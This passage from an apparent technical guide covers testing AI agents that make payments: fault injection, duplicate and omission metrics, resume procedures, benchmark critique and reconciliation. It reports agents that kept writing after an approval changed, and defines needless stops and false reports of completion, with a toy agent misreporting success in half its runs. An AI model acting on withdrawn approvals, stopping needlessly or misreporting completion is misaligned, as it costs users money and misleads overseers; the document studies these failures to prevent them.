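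The checks added 3.22 milliseconds per change on average, and no more than 8.41 milliseconds in 99% of cases. This delay hardly matters for agents that take seconds to decide what to do, but other work on the locked records has to wait. Refusals are the larger drawback. When outside documents and rules changed during 20% of transactions, strict mode completed 80.1% of all transactions and compatible mode completed 92.8%. These figures come from a prototype with simulated agents.

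The results for compatible mode also contain a contradiction. He and Yu describe an order for 60 units when 45 already count towards a limit of 80. The order would bring the total to 105, and they correctly call it invalid when they explain the rule, but their results list the same case as correctly allowed in every run. This may be a slip in the write-up, but if the software did allow the order, their claim that it let no invalid change through is wrong. Strict mode refused the order, so a designer has more reason to trust that mode, at least for payments.

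Neither mode can lock a payment app run by another company. The user may pay Erik just after the harness reads the list and before it sends his payment. The app could prevent this double payment by accepting the harness's payment as a conditional write. Santos-Grueiro tested another arrangement. An approval service issues a permit for one exact action, and the service that makes the change uses up the permit as it does so. The exchange typically took about 50 milliseconds. The permit expires after a set time, which was ten seconds at most in the timing tests. Until then it remains valid even if the user withdraws the approval, so a short expiry is safer.

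### Resuming the task

The harness should treat a resumed task as a new start with old records:

1. Make sure that the stopped run can no longer send anything.
2. Read the current state, including payments that the user made in the meantime.
3. Settle each unknown outcome, or leave its row blocked.
4. Check that keys, access permissions and approvals are still valid.
5. Tell the model what has changed.
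6. Continue with the first open row, and check its approval again just before sending.

The first step matters if a person restarts an agent that only seemed to have stopped. In *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), which is about replacing a running agent's plan, the server likewise revokes the old run's authority as the new one takes over. A framework's own replay command may not safely replace the remaining steps. According to *Airlock*, CrewAI's replay runs every later task again, which on this errand could include payments that have already gone through.

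On the errand, the harness finds at the second step that the user paid Erik $200 at 12:30, and it rejects the old approval at the fourth. It then prompts the user to confirm whether the payment was for the dinner. If the user says yes, the harness marks Erik's row as paid by the user, and only the emails remain.

The fifth step is needed because models don't reliably detect changes themselves. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user changed the request partway through, and found that even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval or another condition changed during the task, and the agent's instructions allowed a write only while all the conditions still held. The table shows how often two of the models completed the task anyway, out of 36 runs each.

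| What the model had to go on | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 25 | 30 |
| A tool for checking the status | 2 | 22 |
| A notice of the change | 1 | 0 |

A plain notice worked for both models. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, which used it after the change in only 12 of its 36 runs, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, still went ahead in 15 of 36 runs with the notice, mostly because it had already issued the write before the notice could arrive. For such a model, the harness should deliver the notice before the model can propose any write.

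## Testing the design with deliberate faults

If one payment in a thousand times out, a reviewer has to watch 300,000 live payments to see 300 timeouts, and any duplicate payments cost somebody real money. Fault injection avoids this by causing faults on purpose in a test. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in the messages between cooperating agents, gives the same reason for using it, which is that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for.

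### Building the sandbox

The reviewer needs a simulated payment app that follows the real app's tool contract, with the same key lifetime, visibility lag and in-flight bound. Whenever money moves, the simulated app adds an entry to an effect ledger that neither the agent nor the harness can read. Xu kept this ledger in a separate database, so a bug in the software's own records couldn't hide a payment from the grader.

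Each fault should be tied to a specific write, such as the first payment to Alex. A fault on "the third call" would hit different actions in different runs, because agents don't all work in the same order. In LIMBO, Li's sandbox, the fault triggers only on a call with the right tool and arguments. If the agent misnames a field, the service returns its real error and the fault stays set for the next matching call.

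The reviewer then runs the errand in pairs, using Sun's method. The agent gets the same timeout in both runs, but the app has paid Alex in only one of them. The two responses must be identical and the simulated clock must advance by the same amount, or the agent could learn the outcome from a clue that no real service would give. An agent that pays again half the time, regardless of what it sees, gets half of the single runs right but only a quarter of the pairs.

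A third run can return the same timeout but pay Alex 90 seconds later. The sandbox has to wait for all pending requests to finish before grading the run, or it will miss a late duplicate payment.

Scripted agents with predictable results are a good way to test the sandbox itself. In LIMBO, a script that retried blindly made duplicates only when the first write had taken effect. A script that checked before retrying failed only when the first write committed late, and one that retried with the same key never made a duplicate. If a reviewer's scripts behave differently, the sandbox probably has a bug.

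The log should also record that each fault occurred. Xu had to run extra trials for lost and delayed replies because the first set hadn't recorded which of the two had happened. Li excludes runs in which the agent never attempted the chosen write, and reports how often that happens. Counting those runs would make the agent look safer than it is, because it can't duplicate a payment it hasn't attempted.

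### What to count

Suppose the agent pays Alex $200 twice and then gets one payment back. Alex ends up with $200, so a grader that checks only the final state would miss the duplicate payment, even though the ledger still shows both.

An unchecked retry is harder to catch when it happens to do no harm. If the first request was lost and the agent pays again without checking, even the ledger shows only one payment. The mistake is visible in the other run of the pair, where the first payment went through and the same retry brings Alex's total to $400.

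For each intended effect *j*, let *r*ⱼ be the number required, *x*ⱼ the number that ever took effect, and *ℓ*ⱼ the number still in place at the end. Each payment in the errand has *r*ⱼ = 1. The first three measures below follow Li's definitions.

- Task success: *ℓ*ⱼ ≥ *r*ⱼ for every *j*, and the agent has damaged no unrelated record.
- Exactly-once success: task success, and *x*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ for every *j*.
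- Duplicates: the sum of max(0, *x*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ).
- Omissions: the sum of max(0, *r*ⱼ − *ℓ*ⱼ).
- Needless stops: the agent stopped or asked for help when its evidence and the tool contract allowed a safe next step.
- False reports of completion: the agent reported the task as completed although an omission or an unrepaired duplicate remained.

The reviewer should judge a stop, like a retry, by what the agent knew at the time. Stopping after a timeout can therefore be right even when the ledger later shows that the payment had failed.

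The table gives the results for three simple agents on 100 pairs of runs. Each run contains one payment, to Alex, and the app's payment list always shows immediately whether the payment went through.

| Agent | Task success | Exactly-once success | Runs with a duplicate | Runs with an omission | Needless stops | False reports of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after any error | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
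| Pays again after any error | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Checks the list, then decides | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first agent creates no duplicates and the second completes every task, so each looks perfect to a reviewer who checks only that result. Both score 50% on exactly-once success, so a reviewer can't distinguish them by that measure alone.

That 50% also depends on the mix of faults. If the request is lost in 90% of runs and the reply in 10%, the same agent, which always pays again, pays exactly once in 90% of runs. The reviewer should therefore report results for each fault separately. An overall score needs a realistic mix, and *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix on incidents from 1,774 MCP repositories. Such records probably understate redelivery, since nobody sees an error to report.

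### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent makes no duplicates in 300 runs with a fault. If its true duplicate rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The reviewer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of runs without a duplicate, 3/*n* approximates this upper limit well. If one duplicate occurs, the reviewer needs about 473 runs to support the same limit.

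Testing with deliberate faults measures how often the agent makes an error after a fault. If one payment in a thousand times out, and 1% of those timeouts lead to a duplicate, timeouts cause one duplicate per 100,000 payments.

Runs that share a task template count for less because they tend to succeed or fail together. If an agent can handle a timeout while billing one customer, it can probably handle the same timeout while billing another. Li corrects for this with an effective sample size:

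*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the average number of runs per template, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 runs spread over 12 templates, *m* is 25. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 300 runs give about as much information as 52 independent ones, and a test that produces no duplicates supports only an upper bound of 5.6% on the rate. The reviewer can't estimate *ρ* from a test in which every run succeeded, so the estimate has to come from an earlier test or from testing a weaker agent.

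Repeating the same trial adds even less information. When Li ran 868 trials a second time, 96% gave the same result on whether there was a duplicate. Testing new tasks is a better use of the budget, unless the agent will only do one task.

A large number of trials can also rest on few model decisions. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but all of them replayed 96 recorded model responses, which contained only 42 distinct proposals. These trials are plenty for testing recovery code against crashes, but they are weak evidence about how models behave.

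Small differences between faults or agents need the same scepticism. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents under simulated faults. Rate limits appear to do the most harm, with a pass rate of 93.75% compared with 98.75% for timeouts, but each figure comes from 80 runs of 20 tasks, so the difference is four passes (75 against 79).

### Testing the stops

The reviewer must also stop the agent and check whether it stays stopped. The third test below assumes that the app accepts keys.

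| Test | How to set it up | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers | Carlos's payment times out, with no key and no in-flight bound, and the simulated user never replies | No second payment to Carlos; the request for approval expires; the report lists him as unknown |
| A limit in the middle of the list | The total limit is $1,000, and the fourth payment's outcome stays unknown | The harness sends the fifth payment, refuses the sixth before it leaves, and reports three as unpaid |
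| A crash between sending and recording | Kill the harness once before the app pays Alex and once after | After the restart, the ledger shows one payment in both runs and the intent record agrees |
| A stop during a retry wait | The user presses stop while the harness is backing off | The harness sends nothing more |

In the second test, the harness passes only if it counts the unknown payment against the limit. If the design sends all eight payments in one call, the harness should refuse the whole call, because the $1,600 total exceeds the limit and the app might otherwise stop halfway through.

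The first test has to use a fault that makes stopping the only safe option. In a side experiment, Li replaced the helpful operator with one who never answered. The share of trials with duplicates hardly changed. For agents left to themselves, it was 26% with the silent operator and 28% with the helpful one, and for agents with the guard it was 34% with either. But agents with the guard asked for help in only 6% of the trials, so most of those trials didn't test what an agent does when nobody answers.

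Xu's list of crash points is a useful start for the crash test: after writing the intent, after marking the action as in flight but before the effect occurs, and after the effect occurs but before recording the result.

The reviewer should write down what counts as a pass before running the tests. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends written criteria for each scenario, covering the expected fallback, the acceptable loss of service and the recovery time. It also recommends testing at least monthly. A new model, a library update or a reworded tool description can change how an agent responds to a timeout, so the tests should also be rerun after any of these changes.

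### What the published benchmarks leave out

Several published tools test agents by injecting faults, but a good score on them is weak evidence that an agent won't make the same payment twice. Li points out that ReliabilityBench and four others discussed here don't track whether a failed write took effect. LIMBO and UndoBench do inject faults after a write has taken effect.

Whether a fault occurs before or after the tool runs determines which behaviour the test rewards. Gupta's fault injector returns a timeout without running the tool, and *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) also applies faults before execution. In both benchmarks, a timed-out payment therefore never happened, so paying again at once is always right. Gupta concludes that agents handle timeouts well, but the result covers only lost requests, where retrying without checking works.

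*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a normal run and then replays it with one tool response changed, so that the reviewer can trace any difference to that fault. With a Llama model, adding automatic retries raised the number of timeout tests passed from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. The score doesn't measure how many times a write took effect, so an agent could pass even if its retries paid Alex twice. Retries also raised the passes on refused permissions from 3 to 10, probably because the fault affects only one call, whereas a real service would most likely refuse again.

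In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) test agents that use websites by putting a proxy between the agent and the site. The proxy can replace a page with an error, and they expect the agent to refresh the page and retry, as a person would. Refreshing is sensible when a page fails to load, but refreshing after submitting a payment form may submit it again. The first payment may already have gone through, because the proxy can replace the reply after the site has handled the request.

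AgentChaos changes the language model's replies and does not simulate faults in outside services, but it covers a danger that the other tests miss. One of its faults cuts a reply off at 30% of its length. If that happened to a list of eight coworkers to pay, the harness might receive two names, pay both people and report success.

| Benchmark | What it injects | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench, by Gupta | Timeouts, rate limits, incomplete or outdated data, changed field names | Rate limits did the most harm, though by only a few runs |
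| ToolMisuseBench, by Sigdel and Baral | Timeouts, rate limits, authorization failures, changed field names, rewritten error messages | Three scripted agents each completed 25% of 1,000 tasks; the study tested no language model |
| AgentCheck, by Mazumder and Lia | Errors, and wrong, outdated or empty data without an error | Agents passed over 9 in 10 tests with tool errors but under 5 in 10 with silent bad data |
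| WAREX, by Kara and colleagues | Network errors, server errors, page scripts that load late | Network errors cut GPT-4o's success on one set of web tasks from 12.4% to 3.7% |
| AgentChaos | Errors, timeouts, and empty, cut-off or garbled model replies | Cut-off replies did the most harm, because they look like valid output |

The finding about silent bad data also matters for payments, since an outdated payment list is one example. ToolMisuseBench also shows why a reviewer needs several measures. In its tests, adding a repair step raised the score for recovery after timeouts from 0% to 50%, but success on the same tasks stayed at about 50%.

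### Checking live payments against the records

A sandbox contains only the faults that somebody thought of, so once the agent handles real money, the operator should regularly reconcile the agent's intent records against the payment service's own list. Once a day would be reasonable for the payments errand, and more often for an agent that pays hundreds of people.

The comparison has to run in both directions. Checking each intent record against the payments finds missing payments, but it can miss payments with no matching record. The comparison must also count the matches for each record, or it will miss Alex's second $200 payment. An identifier in each payment lets the operator separate the agent's payments from those the user made by hand.

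As with any read-back, the operator has to wait until the in-flight bound and the visibility lag have passed before comparing a record. If the service publishes no bound, the operator should compare the same records again on later days. The comparison program should have read-only access, and it should read the payment list with its own code so that it doesn't share the harness's bugs.

| Mismatch | Possible cause | What it should trigger |
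|---|---|---|
| The record is unknown, and the service shows one payment | A lost reply | Mark the row as paid |
| The record shows a payment, and the service has none | A reversed payment, or a response that the harness misread | Mark the row as unknown and investigate before paying again |
| One record, two payments | Redelivery, a hidden retry or an expired key | Stop new payments through that tool and tell the user |
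| A payment with the agent's identifier but no record | A lost record, or a second copy of the agent | Stop every copy and withdraw its access to the account |
| The amount or recipient differs | An error in the request or an outdated account name | Stop the errand and show the user both versions |

Nothing in this process should send or reclaim money automatically. The user may prefer to settle a duplicate with Alex in person.

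There is little direct evidence on how well reconciliation works for agents. Xu tested it only after planted faults, in a simulated service where the software could consult a complete record of effects. A real payment list may be late or incomplete, so some mismatches will be false alarms.

Every confirmed mismatch should become a new test in the sandbox. The operator can also compare the number of duplicates with the number expected from the tests. Suppose one payment in a thousand times out, and the duplicate rate after a timeout was below 1% in the tests. Over 100,000 payments, timeouts should then cause about one duplicate at most. If reconciliation finds 20, the sandbox is missing a fault, and redelivery is the first one to look for.
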